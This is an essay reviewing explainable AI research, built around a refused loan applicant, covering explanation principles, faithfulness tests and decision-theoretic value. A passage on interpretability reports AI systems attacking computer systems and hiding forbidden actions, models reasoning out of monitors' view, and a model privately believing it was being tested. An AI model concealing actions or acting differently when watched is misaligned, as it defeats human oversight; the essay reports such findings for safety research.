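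Alam and Mueller (2021) provide better evidence on timing in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*. They had 80 students play a patient with abdominal pain and fatigue over six simulated weeks, which took about 20 minutes. A simulated system called MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause. When the patient did not improve, it ordered more tests and changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease. A control group received no explanations. Another group began with a tutorial on how MediBot made diagnoses in general, including an example in which its first diagnosis was wrong. The third group received reasons for each week's decision and a chart of how likely each disease was.

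The weekly reasons raised satisfaction mainly around the change of diagnosis, with little effect before it or after the new diagnosis had resolved the case. The tutorial had warned students that the diagnosis might change, but it did little to raise their ratings at the time. At the end, students in both explanation groups agreed more strongly than the control group that they understood why MediBot had changed its mind. Mueller and colleagues cite Alam's earlier thesis for a different pattern, in which local explanations improve immediate satisfaction and global ones affect the final sense of understanding. In the published comparisons, however, the two explanation groups did not differ significantly in their final ratings, so the finding about timing is more secure. The study collected only ratings and did not test what the students had understood.

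The principle of context holds that the best explanation depends on who wants it and what for. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), an earlier review by part of the same team, cites experiments by Nadya Vasilyeva and colleagues in which learners' goals determined what counted as a good explanation. Hoffman and colleagues add that some people like a single cause, while others find simple accounts unsatisfying. Experts may prefer less detail, presumably because they can fill in the links between causes themselves. Mueller and colleagues find it remarkable that most proposed XAI systems give everyone the same explanation.

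The 2023 list splits this principle in two, with one part for the user's needs and one for the goals of the work. This helps because one person can have different needs in different roles. A loan officer may be privately curious about the formula, but the job requires explaining refusals to other people, so the officer also needs an explanation to pass on. Someone who trains loan officers needs to know how the formula misleads people as well as how it works. Hoffman and colleagues also observe that some people need access to an engineer or vendor they trust, which no display can replace. A designer would start by listing the roles and what each has to do, and might then build several explanations or set up a phone line to an engineer or vendor.

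Both lists include the principle that explaining should be a continuing process. One reason is technical rather than psychological. Machine-learning systems change when developers retrain them, so an old explanation can become false. Suppose the refused applicant spends a year reducing debts to 9 thousand, as the bank's letter suggested, but the bank has meanwhile changed the weights in its model. The advice was correct when the bank gave it but may now be useless. A designer following this principle would tell people when something important has changed and avoid repeating what they already know. Hoffman and colleagues extend the principle to two-way interaction, in which users also correct the system. They cite several research systems that work this way but concede that the idea needs more development.

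The 2023 list also includes a new principle, that people do not necessarily engage with explanations. Hoffman and colleagues base it mainly on an experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, in which people made better decisions about nutrition when the system gave them an explanation without a recommendation. In 2021 Mueller and colleagues had already cited a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues showing that people didn't use interpretability tools as the designers intended, and had taken it as a sign of how much users need to explain things to themselves. By 2023 the team was less confident that users would make the effort.

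*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) offers a theory of when people will seek explanations. It draws on Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, who proposed that people decide whether to seek information by how they expect it to affect their ability to act, their feelings and their understanding of the world. Each expected effect can be positive, negative or zero, and people misjudge all three. Someone who trusts a system to be right sees little use in checking its reasons. Someone who fears bad news may skip the section headed "limitations". Someone who has used an assistant for weeks may assume they already know how it works. People can also seek too much, for example by repeatedly asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome they cannot change.

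Their position paper reports no experiment, but it helps with a tension in the 2023 list. One principle is that users are motivated to make sense of a system, and another is that they may ignore what it offers. Both can be true if motivation depends on what people expect to gain. A refused applicant who thinks nothing can be done may not read past the first line of the letter, and a better table of shares further down won't change that. The bank might help more by opening the letter with the fact that a smaller debt would have changed the decision.

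### What to show

The two lists agree most closely on the principle of contrast, although the wording has become more cautious. Its 2021 title was "The power of differences and contrast", whereas the 2023 wording is only that explanations "tend to work better" with them. Mueller and colleagues support the principle with Miller's survey and the logic of experiments. Designers interviewed for *Questioning the AI* described explanations that lacked such contrasts. One had used LIME on a model that predicted clothing sales. The output attributed a poor forecast to a boot cut, and the designer wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. The researchers add that a model often doesn't contain the alternative the user has in mind, which is one reason to let users type it in.

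Mueller and colleagues advise developers to decide first what users should learn and then work out which contrasts would teach it. Examples need to be chosen with the same care. Random examples may not help at all, but a pair of cases on either side of a decision boundary shows where the boundary is.

Adam White and Artur d'Avila Garcez object that counterfactuals explain little because they don't supply a causal model. Someone who learns that the bank would have approved them with debts of 9 thousand still doesn't know how it weighs debts. Hoffman and colleagues answer that an explanation isn't finished once someone has received and understood it. In their view, a counterfactual shows people that they can explore the system, and how. This is a good defence of counterfactuals in software that lets people try further changes, but a weak one for a counterfactual printed in a letter, where there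 is nothing to explore.

Hoffman and colleagues add that contrasts may be useful only to people who already have a mental model of normal behaviour, since nobody can recognise a wrong output without knowing what a right one looks like. The same condition applies to failures, which come up throughout both papers although neither list has a separate principle for them. Mueller and Klein had argued in 2011 that people should learn about intelligent software by using it and watching it succeed and fail, so that they discover the limits of its competence. But because failures are so memorable, one that people don't understand may only frustrate them and make them distrust the system. A designer would therefore show ordinary cases first and explain each failure.

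Two of the 2021 principles are to build explanatory systems instead of single explanations, and to combine methods. Mueller and colleagues say that an algorithm's raw output is rarely useful by itself and needs support from instructions, tutorials, comparisons or tools for exploring. They suggest, for instance, that saliency maps for several related examples may help more than either maps or examples alone. Alam and Mueller's second experiment gives some support for combining methods. Written reasons combined with pictures and examples raised satisfaction and trust more than written reasons alone, again mainly around the change of diagnosis.

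Neither principle was kept as such in 2023, although the related point about mixing local and global explanations was. Dropping them may have been wise, because "Combine methods" sets no limit on how many methods a developer should use, and the same paper warns that people may trust a system more simply because they have more information about it. The second experiment can't distinguish this effect from a real benefit of combining methods, because it measured satisfaction and trust, which would rise in either case.

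### How to evaluate an explanation

That warning comes from a 2021 principle that explanations may affect satisfaction, trust, knowledge and performance in different ways. According to two neighbouring principles, developers should choose their measures accordingly, and understanding is the central aim because it leads to appropriate trust and better performance. That last claim is empirical, and the principle includes no evidence for it.

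*Metrics for Explainable AI* had already provided measures. It distinguishes the goodness of an explanation, which independent judges can assess with a checklist, from satisfaction, the degree to which users feel they understand. Using a checklist to judge statements is somewhat awkward, because the same paper denies that being an explanation is a property of statements. Hoffman and colleagues deal with this by treating the checklist as a preliminary judgment that users may overturn.

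The evidence for their satisfaction scale comes from a fairly easy test. Eight volunteers rated explanations of things such as cruise control, some written by experts and others made deliberately bad with irrelevant details and mistakes. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30, a large difference, but with so few people it was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The scale may not be able to distinguish helpful explanations from merely reassuring ones.

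The 2023 list replaces these three principles with advice on how to run a study. Two of its principles develop the 2021 statement that "work matters". Researchers should use realistic tasks, and their participants should be representative users and experts in the field. Hoffman and colleagues argue against developing an explanation system on a convenient proxy task such as classifying birds. They say researchers often assume one person doing one task with one program, whereas people at work use several systems and may share a tool with colleagues who have other goals. The task must also be hard enough that people need help, since they won't bother to understand an AI system they can always outperform. Early tests with non-experts on simplified tasks can be useful, but the results may not apply to real work.

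By this standard, the MediBot experiments only weakly support the other principles, because their participants were psychology students pretending to be ill and nothing depended on the diagnosis. In fairness, it would be unethical to misdiagnose real patients for an experiment. Following the advice also takes longer. A bank can test a letter on fifty members of the public in an afternoon, but it needs months to find out what refused applicants did after reading one.

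The last principle on the list is to "get inside the heads" of users. Hoffman and colleagues recommend cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for finding out how people think through a task. They also recommend asking participants afterwards what problems they found and why they think the AI system did what it did. The answers help developers interpret performance data. For example, if half the applicants choose the wrong remedy after reading the table of shares, an interview can reveal how they misread it.

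The 2021 list included a warning for developers that, even in a well-run study, an explanation may win people's trust without teaching them anything. The 2023 list has no direct counterpart to that warning, which is a drawback of the change in principles.

### The Self-Explanation Scorecard

Even if people explain systems to themselves, developers still have to decide what to give them. *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) offers a scale for appraising and comparing what different systems provide. Mueller and colleagues present its eight levels alongside their principles. The table below applies the levels to the refused loan and shows what happened to each one in a revised version of the scale.

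| Level in 2021 | What the system provides | For the refused loan | Level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Null | Nothing | A letter announcing the refusal | Null, below level 1 |
| 2. Features | The inputs or image regions that the system used | The shares of −5, −4 and +2 | 1 |
| 3. Successes | Cases it got right | Someone whom the bank approved and who repaid | 2 |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how it works | A note that income and years employed add points and debts take them away | None |
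| 5. AI reasoning | The rules or weights behind its choices | The formula and the pass mark of 12 | 4 |
| 6. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Someone whom the bank approved and who defaulted | 3 |
| 7. Comparisons | Counterfactuals, or similar cases that differ in some respect | The fact that debts of 9 thousand would have won approval | 6, as "exploration" |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | The reasons for its mistakes | The reason why the formula misjudged the person who defaulted | 5 |

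The order reflects the complexity of the reasoning that each kind of material supports. Mueller and colleagues suppose that a higher level generally gives people more relevant material, but they say it will not always be more effective than a lower one. In the loan example, an applicant who only wants to know how to get approved next year will learn more from the counterfactual than from a diagnosis of somebody else's default. The diagnosis may be the most valuable item in the table for a regulator or a loan officer.

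Feature attributions rank just above no explanation at all. Mueller and colleagues say that features alone don't help much with understanding how an AI system works, but become useful alongside examples of its successes and failures. The applicant's table of shares leaves out both the pass mark and the remedy, and a counterfactual would supply the remedy. Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane's related idea, the semi-factual, would also help. It describes a change that would have made no difference, such as earning 3 thousand more, and so prevents the mistake that the table of shares encourages.

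The explanations so far concern how to satisfy the formula, but its failures raise the question of whether it is a good test of risk. Suppose the bank told the applicant that it had refused someone with the same three figures, and that this person then borrowed elsewhere and repaid every instalment. The applicant would now know that a score of 9 doesn't prove that someone is a bad risk. Suppose the bank had also found that the formula was wrong because it treats every thousand of debt alike, while nearly all of that person's debt was a student loan whose repayments fell whenever income fell. If the applicant's debts are of the same kind, the applicant has a specific reason to ask a loan officer to look again, which neither the shares nor the counterfactual could have provided.

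Such material is harder to produce than a table of shares. A bank sees which approved borrowers default, but it seldom learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it knows least about the mistakes that matter most to those applicants. Someone also has to work out the cause of each mistake, and a bank may not want to publish the results.

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), by a team that again included Hoffman, Klein and Mueller, revises the scale and uses it to score 34 systems from the research literature. The revision drops the mechanisms level. It moves failures below AI reasoning but keeps them above successes, because a failure can rule out a wrong idea about how a system works, whereas a success can only suggest how it works. Exploration replaces comparisons and moves above diagnosis. The revision also adds a new top level, interactive adaptation,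 at which users' feedback improves the system and its explanations.

The systems scored better than the psychologists' complaints might lead readers to expect. By the paper's individual scores, nine systems offered only features, 12 reached exploration and two reached interactive adaptation, though its conclusion gives 11 for the top two levels together. In an earlier check, five of the 11 systems in DARPA's programme offered only features. No system scored at diagnosis of failures. One explained why self-driving cars had accidents, but it scored higher because it also let users explore, and a system's score is the highest level that any part of it reaches.

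That scoring rule overrates some systems. One of the 34 produces counterfactuals for loans, such as the statement that someone with an income of $30,000 would have got the loan with $45,000. It scores at the exploration level, although reading such a statement involves no exploring. The refused applicant's bank could therefore move from level 1 to level 6 by adding one such line to its letter, and offering the calculator that lets applicants try their own figures would not raise its score any further. Another system in the sample states a rule for good loans, with minimum values for a risk estimate and the number of satisfactory past accounts. It scores only at the AI reasoning level, though an applicant could use the rule to work out many counterfactuals.

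The first two raters agreed on only about half of the systems, partly because it wasn't always clear what counted as a success or a failure. The team reached full agreement only after three rounds of scoring, during which it discussed disagreements and refined the definitions. Even then, it placed two image-retrieval systems on different levels, although their descriptions were almost identical and both learn from users' corrections. The paper acknowledges that assigning levels requires judgment and that the levels form only a rank order, so level 6 is not twice as explanatory as level 3.

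It also leaves open whether explanations at higher levels give people better mental models. The bank could test this by giving some applicants the table of shares, others the counterfactual and others the calculator, then asking them all to predict the scores of people they had never seen.

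## The case for starting from the model

Before the bank compares the table of shares with the counterfactual and the calculator, it could do a simpler check of whether each one describes the formula accurately. Researchers who start from the model want this check to come first. If an explanation misdescribes the model, people who understand the explanation perfectly will believe something false, so a wrong explanation that teaches well will do more harm than one that nobody reads.

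### Convincing and false

Suppose the sealed box also takes points off for certain postcodes, but the bank's refusal letter lists only income and debts. Applicants would probably find the letter clear and believable, because they expect banks to care about income and debts. A study might show that applicants read the letter to the end, remembered it and were satisfied with it, but the researchers still wouldn't know that postcodes affected the score.

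*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines the rules for US lenders, who must state their principal reasons when they refuse someone credit. The official interpretation requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lawmakers hoped that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less. That can only work if lenders give their real reasons. Otherwise, a lender could refuse someone because of their race and blame a short credit history.

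In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. They say researchers often confuse the two, and they want researchers to test faithfulness without considering how persuasive an explanation is. They consider a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", so they think researchers should measure faithfulness by degrees.

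In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), the same two researchers call pursuing plausibility an ethical issue, because persuasion serves whoever gives the explanation. That counts against Miller's suggestion that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better.

People are also poor at spotting a false explanation by looking at it. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that feature attribution and several other AI interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible-looking explanations of networks that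 have random internal values and have learned nothing. A saliency map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks right to a person whether or not the network can recognise birds.

### Deleting an input to check its share

A deletion test compares an explanation with the model directly. The tester removes an input, usually by replacing it with a neutral value, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In the loan example, the neutral values are the average applicant's. Setting the refused applicant's income to the average of 40 gives 20 − 12 + 6 = 14, which is 5 more than the original score of 9. This matches the table, which gave income a share of −5.

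| Input set to the average | New score | Change | Share in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from 30 to 40 | 14 | +5 | −5 |
| Debts, from 12 to 8 | 13 | +4 | −4 |
| Years employed, from 6 to 4 | 7 | −2 | +2 |

The other two shares also pass this test, as do combinations. For example, setting both income and debts to the average raises the score by 9. If a programming error had swapped the shares of income and years employed, the test would have exposed it, but the applicant could not have noticed.

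Even if the test result is perfect, the applicant may not learn that lower debts would also have won approval, and may take the largest share as advice to earn more. The test can't detect these misunderstandings because it involves only the table and the formula. To find them, the bank would have to ask applicants questions such as what the score would be with debts of 9 thousand.

Still, the test has practical advantages over a user study. With 10,000 refused applicants and three inputs, a computer has to make only 30,000 deletions, and another team that repeats them on the same model will get the same numbers. Researchers can also compare several explanation methods on the same data. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) hopes that XAI will eventually have a shared challenge like ImageNet, the image-classification contest that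 computer-vision researchers accepted as a measure of progress. Such a contest would probably be impractical if every entry needed a new group of participants.

A user study also tests several things at once. If applicants misread the table of shares, the cause may be the method that calculated the shares, the layout, the wording or the choice of participants. Zemla and Corral shifted people's ratings of their own understanding just by changing the photographs. A developer who wants to know whether SHAP or LIME describes a model better could easily end up measuring differences in graphic design instead.

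Some users need accuracy more than ease. A developer trying to find out why the bank's software refuses reliable borrowers will tolerate an ugly table. Shanklin and colleagues note that an unfaithful explanation, however, could lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. They make a similar point about a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence.

### Why faithfulness tests disagree

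Computed tests often disagree with one another, which weakens the argument for them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one measure often came last by another. Researchers usually can't settle these disagreements by checking the true attributions. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that these are unknown in most cases, so the scores give only a rough idea of how methods compare.

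Some of the disagreement comes from faults in the tests. Covering part of a photograph, for instance, may change the output because the resulting picture is unlike any the model learned from. But Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from a more basic problem, that an attribution doesn't specify what is being claimed about the model.

In the loan formula, for example, LIME gave income a weight of 0.5 and the table of shares gave it −5, and both numbers are right. The deletion test checks whether the number matches the whole change in the score, so the share passes and the weight fails. Another test, explanation infidelity, multiplies each number by the size of the change to its input before comparing the result with the change in the score. If income rises by 10 thousand, the weight correctly predicts a rise of 5 points, while the share predicts a fall of 50, so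 the weight passes and the share fails. Each test is reasonable if one already knows which kind of number it is checking.

Tests also differ in what they put in place of a deleted input. As examples of how to choose reasons, the US rules let a lender compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed earn 32, owe 7 and have worked for 3 years on average, which gives a score of 12. Replacing the refused applicant's income with theirs raises the score by 1, and replacing debts raises it by 5. The table of shares, which was fully correct under the previous test, is now wrong for both inputs, and debts replace income as the main reason. Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison close to the pass mark for refusal notices, because a notice is supposed to show applicants where they fell short.

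Interactions between inputs cause a further split. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a notice. It takes the difference in score between a refused applicant and an approved one and divides it among the inputs, using the same averaging over orders as SHAP. In their example, where a higher score means more risk, missed payments add 3 points and recent applications for credit add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points only when they occur together, so the procedure gives each of them 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore names missed payments and recent applications.

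But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it. The next table compares this notice with another that names credit use. One column shows how far the risk falls when both named factors change to the approved applicant's values. The other shows how many of the original 9.5 points remain when all factors except those two change instead.

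| Reasons in the notice | Sum of shares | Fall when the named factors change | Points left when the others change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, recent applications | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments, heavy credit use | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The second notice does better when the named factors are deleted, because the decision depended more on them. The first does better when only the named factors are kept, because they go further towards producing the refusal by themselves. To choose between the notices, someone would have to decide which of these properties makes a factor a "principal reason". Deletion isn't a safe default, because it can miss factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing only one makes no difference, so deleting them one at a time makes both seem irrelevant.

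Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a real requirement, but one that has to be specified for each use. This seems right, and it limits what a developer can claim. Calling an explanation "faithful" without further detail means little, but anyone with access to the model can check a claim like "this number is how far the score would move if your income were average".

### What computed scores were meant to stand for

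Functional evaluation scores explanations with computed metrics, without human participants. The usual reference for it is *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which lists it as one of three levels of evaluation. The paper defines interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human, so all three levels concern human understanding, including the one without participants.

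In application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanations in real work. The bank might have loan officers review actual refusals with and without the table of shares, and count the mistaken refusals they catch in each case. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare the results with how much an explanation from another person helps.

Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people but simplifies the task, which makes it cheaper and lets researchers recruit members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or work out what change would produce a different output. The last task would identify the applicant who wrongly thinks that earning 3 thousand more is enough.

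Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim found it appealing because even simple experiments with people take time, money and ethical approval that a machine-learning researcher may not have. They thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or measure being used. For example, if experiments had shown that people can follow decision trees of up to ten branches, researchers could compare algorithms by the accuracy of their ten-branch trees without recruiting anyone else. They also allowed it for methods that aren't yet mature and when experiments on people would be unethical.

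To connect the levels, they imagined a huge table with real tasks as its rows and explanation methods as its columns. Each cell would record how well a method had helped people with a task, and algorithms would search the table for the factors that matter. They admitted that filling the table would take a lot of resources, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application. Less demanding experiments on simplified tasks could test guesses about those factors, such as how much time users have or how many pieces of information an explanation contains.

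Faithfulness doesn't fit this scheme well. The size of a decision tree is a stand-in for how easily people can follow it, so researchers can validate that measure only by testing it with people. A deletion test measures a relation between an explanation and a model, so it requires participants only when a researcher treats a high score as a sign that the explanation is useful.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed recent conference papers for their position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, and more than half claimed to test faithfulness. They complain that researchers often optimise faithfulness metrics without checking whether better scores go with better results for users. They call the outcome a "phantom" category of evaluation, precise but practically meaningless. They propose validating each metric with people on a particular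 task, then using it as a cheaper complement to further studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for something similar nine years earlier.

### Research on what happens inside models

Some researchers who study models have never aimed to explain decisions to borrowers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its interpretability team wants to make models safer by understanding them, particularly by finding problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. The readers of this work are specialists who can spend weeks on one finding, so laypeople don't need to be able to follow it. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this distinction and mainly criticise methods that promise to help users.

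The leading teams have nevertheless moved towards practical uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems, using empirical feedback to measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, and it now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months.

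One of Lindsey's reasons for starting from the model is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor what a model writes may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this behaviour.

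Some researchers are still ambitious about understanding the mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata draws on work at the interpretability company Goodfire to argue that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models, and that earlier evidence that networks were hopelessly tangled was misread. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which turns a model's internal state into ordinary text. The tool starts as two copies of the model. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. In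 a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, so the team checked its findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. An accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the numbers, but a human reader may not take the same information from it as the second copy of the model does. People, including specialists, also mistake plausibility for truth most easily when they read fluent prose, so the psychology of explanation matters here too, even though the purpose is different.

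### The psychologists' reply

Psychologists can accept most of this case, since none of their principles requires a false explanation. They reply that faithfulness is usually necessary but doesn't show that anyone understands. MYCIN's explanations were faithful, but Clancey's medical students couldn't learn from them why the rules held.

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who are mostly machine-learning researchers, agree and give further examples. A counterfactual can match a model's decision boundary perfectly and still be useless because it requires the applicant to be younger. A saliency map may correctly highlight a lesion the radiologist had already found, without helping them decide what to do about it. They even accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

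The advantages of computed tests also look smaller from this perspective. Tests of faithfulness are easy to run, but they don't measure understanding. The interface's influence is a nuisance to someone comparing SHAP with LIME, but a borrower only sees an attribution as words or pictures on a page, so a result that depends on the page is informative. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the study by Kaur and colleagues as evidence that even expert practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse.

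The remaining dispute is mainly about the order of work. It makes sense to run a deletion test before recruiting participants, because a table that fails it isn't worth showing to anyone. But the developer first has to choose a test, and that means deciding what the table claims. Jacovi and Goldberg came to a similar view, although they insist on faithfulness. They proposed, as Shanklin and colleagues describe it, that an explanation should be faithful to the causal story people read into it.

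A developer who accepted this would have to find out how applicants read the table before testing it. If most of them read the largest share as advice about where an extra 3 thousand would help most, the developer would test the claim that adding it to income helps more than using it to pay off debts. That claim is false, so the table fails even though all its numbers are correct.

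## The case for starting from the work or the decision

To learn how applicants read the table, the bank has to ask them. A psychologist would already have some idea of what to expect, for instance that people may take a comparison with the average as advice. Other researchers also want explanations to suit the people who receive them, but doubt that general findings about the mind are the best place to start. Many researchers in human-computer interaction start with the particular people and organisation that will use a system. Decision theorists start with a decision and ask how much an explanation could improve it.

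### Asking the people who will use the system

Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, want designers to understand "who" the human is, including what people know, what they value, how they relate to one another and the social setting of the system. They also want researchers to look beyond one person using one computer.

Suppose a loan officer suspects that the formula is too hard on people with student loans. Knowing that a colleague approved three such applicants last year despite the formula, and that all three are repaying, would help the officer more than the table of shares, which can't settle the question. Liao and Varshney call the display of such information social transparency. Liao, Ehsan, Riedl and others designed a screen that shows, alongside the technical explanation, who the earlier users were, what they did with the system's advice, when and why. Most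 of the psychological research on explanation wouldn't lead a designer to such a screen, though Keil's point that laypeople get by on knowing whom to ask comes close.

Liao and collaborators propose finding out what users need by starting with the questions they ask, then choosing methods that answer those questions. A counterfactual suits an applicant who asks how to get approved. An officer who asks how often the formula is wrong about people like the applicant needs the bank's records, which no feature attribution can replace. The aim is what Liao and Varshney call actionable understanding, which means enough understanding to serve the person's purpose in seeking an explanation.

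*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) is built around three questions: who needs the explanation, what needs explaining, and how to deliver it. As a starting point, the paper matches SHAP and LIME with developers and auditors, and counterfactuals with auditors, professionals such as doctors, and people affected by the decisions.

Dhar and colleagues then imagine a hospital whose model predicts which heart-failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The user is a clinician who has to decide quickly whether to intervene. They nevertheless choose SHAP, and expect good presentation to make it understandable. The top three factors in the clinician's chart are a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15). The accompanying sentence leaves out the blood pressure and names several earlier readmissions instead, so a clinician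 who read only the sentence would miss something treatable. The explanation was also supposed to support action, but nobody can undo an emergency admission, and the chart doesn't show whether treating the blood pressure would keep the patient out of hospital.

So a team can ask all three questions and still produce a poor explanation. Dhar and colleagues offer the case only as an illustration and call for studies of how people use explanations in practice, with those people taking part in the evaluation. They argue more persuasively that once the team has chosen the clinician as the user, the patient gets no explanation, even though the prediction is about the patient. The psychologists' lists focus on adapting an explanation to its recipient and offer little guidance on who should receive one.

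Some evidence suggests that explanation needs vary between systems. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), 13 participants read twelve written descriptions of people using software and marked the steps where they would want an explanation. Researchers identified 153 needs in the participants' notes, and both the number and the types of need differed between systems. Because the participants didn't use the software themselves, they may have missed needs that arise only in use. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) combined interviews with observation of home care in Germany. The people there differed in technical and language skills, worked under time pressure, and needed help with both immediate tasks and longer-term learning.

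Psychologists would welcome both studies. Hoffman and colleagues also ask for representative users and realistic tasks, and their cognitive task analysis is much like interviewing carers at work. Liao and Varshney, in turn, use psychology. They draw on Miller's survey and on dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking. The disagreement is about how much a designer can know before meeting the users.

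The bank's officers have four minutes for each file, which no one could learn from general psychology. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes explaining AI as teamwork, and argues that managers have to allow time for it and help settle when and for how long people may look into a result. If the bank doesn't allow that time, its officers won't read even a better explanation.

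Interviews, however, can miss misunderstandings that psychology can help uncover. An applicant who is sure they should work on their income won't report having misunderstood the table. The interviewer has to suspect the mistake and ask for a prediction that would reveal it. A bank that relies on interviews alone may therefore build what its applicants asked for without correcting the misunderstanding. It may also spend months rediscovering a mistake that other lenders already know about.

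### What an explanation adds to a decision

Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, complains that XAI researchers have never properly established what an explanation is supposed to do. Hullman thinks anyone who proposes a new method should name a task and describe how people would use the method to do it better.

The paper behind the essay supplies the mathematics. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describe a task by the actions available, the possible states of the world, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a when the state is s. The decision-maker doesn't know the state but sees some information v. The best average payoff that anyone could achieve with that information is

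R(v) = E [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

The inner part is the expected payoff of the best action once v is known, and the outer E averages it over all the cases that come up. Someone without any information has to take the same action every time, and can achieve at most

R(∅) = max over a of E( u(a, s) )

The value of the information is R(v) − R(∅). If the decision-maker already sees the facts of the case, x, and the model's output, ŷ, the expected gain from adding an explanation z is

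gain = R(x, ŷ, z) − R(x, ŷ)

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications that fell just short of a scoring formula's pass mark. The bank earns 2,000 on a loan that is repaid, loses 6,000 on a default and gets nothing from a refusal. The application form lists each person's type of debt, which the formula doesn't use, and nothing else on the form helps predict who will repay.

| Main debt | Applications | Would repay | Would default | Average result of approving (thousands) |
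|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student loan | 50 | 45 | 5 | +1.2 |
| Other | 50 | 25 | 25 | −2.0 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 30 | −0.4 |

Without information on individual applicants, the officer should refuse everybody, so R(∅) is 0. An officer who reads the forms should approve the student-loan group and refuse the rest, which earns 60 thousand, or 0.6 thousand per application. The information on the forms is therefore worth 0.6.

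The officer could also be given the table of shares. Software calculates the shares from the figures on the form and the formula's output, so for an officer who has already taken all of that into account, the chance of repayment is the same with or without the table. The best action is also the same, so R(x, ŷ, z) equals R(x, ŷ) and the gain is zero. Guo and colleagues prove this in general with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. They call such an explanation a "garbling" of the features and the prediction, meaning that it can lose information about the state but can't add any.

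The result assumes that the explanation is derived only from the case and the model's output, with no further evidence about the state. It also assumes that the decision-maker sees everything that went into the explanation and knows how often each combination of facts goes with each outcome. The decision-maker must then update beliefs correctly and choose the best action, with no limit on time or effort. An officer who met these conditions would already know that the formula is wrong for 90 per cent of refused applicants with student loans, but an ordinary officer would learn a great deal from being told.

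The refused applicant is asking for an explanation because they don't know how scores change with income and debts. Assuming that they already know this removes the problem the explanation is meant to solve.

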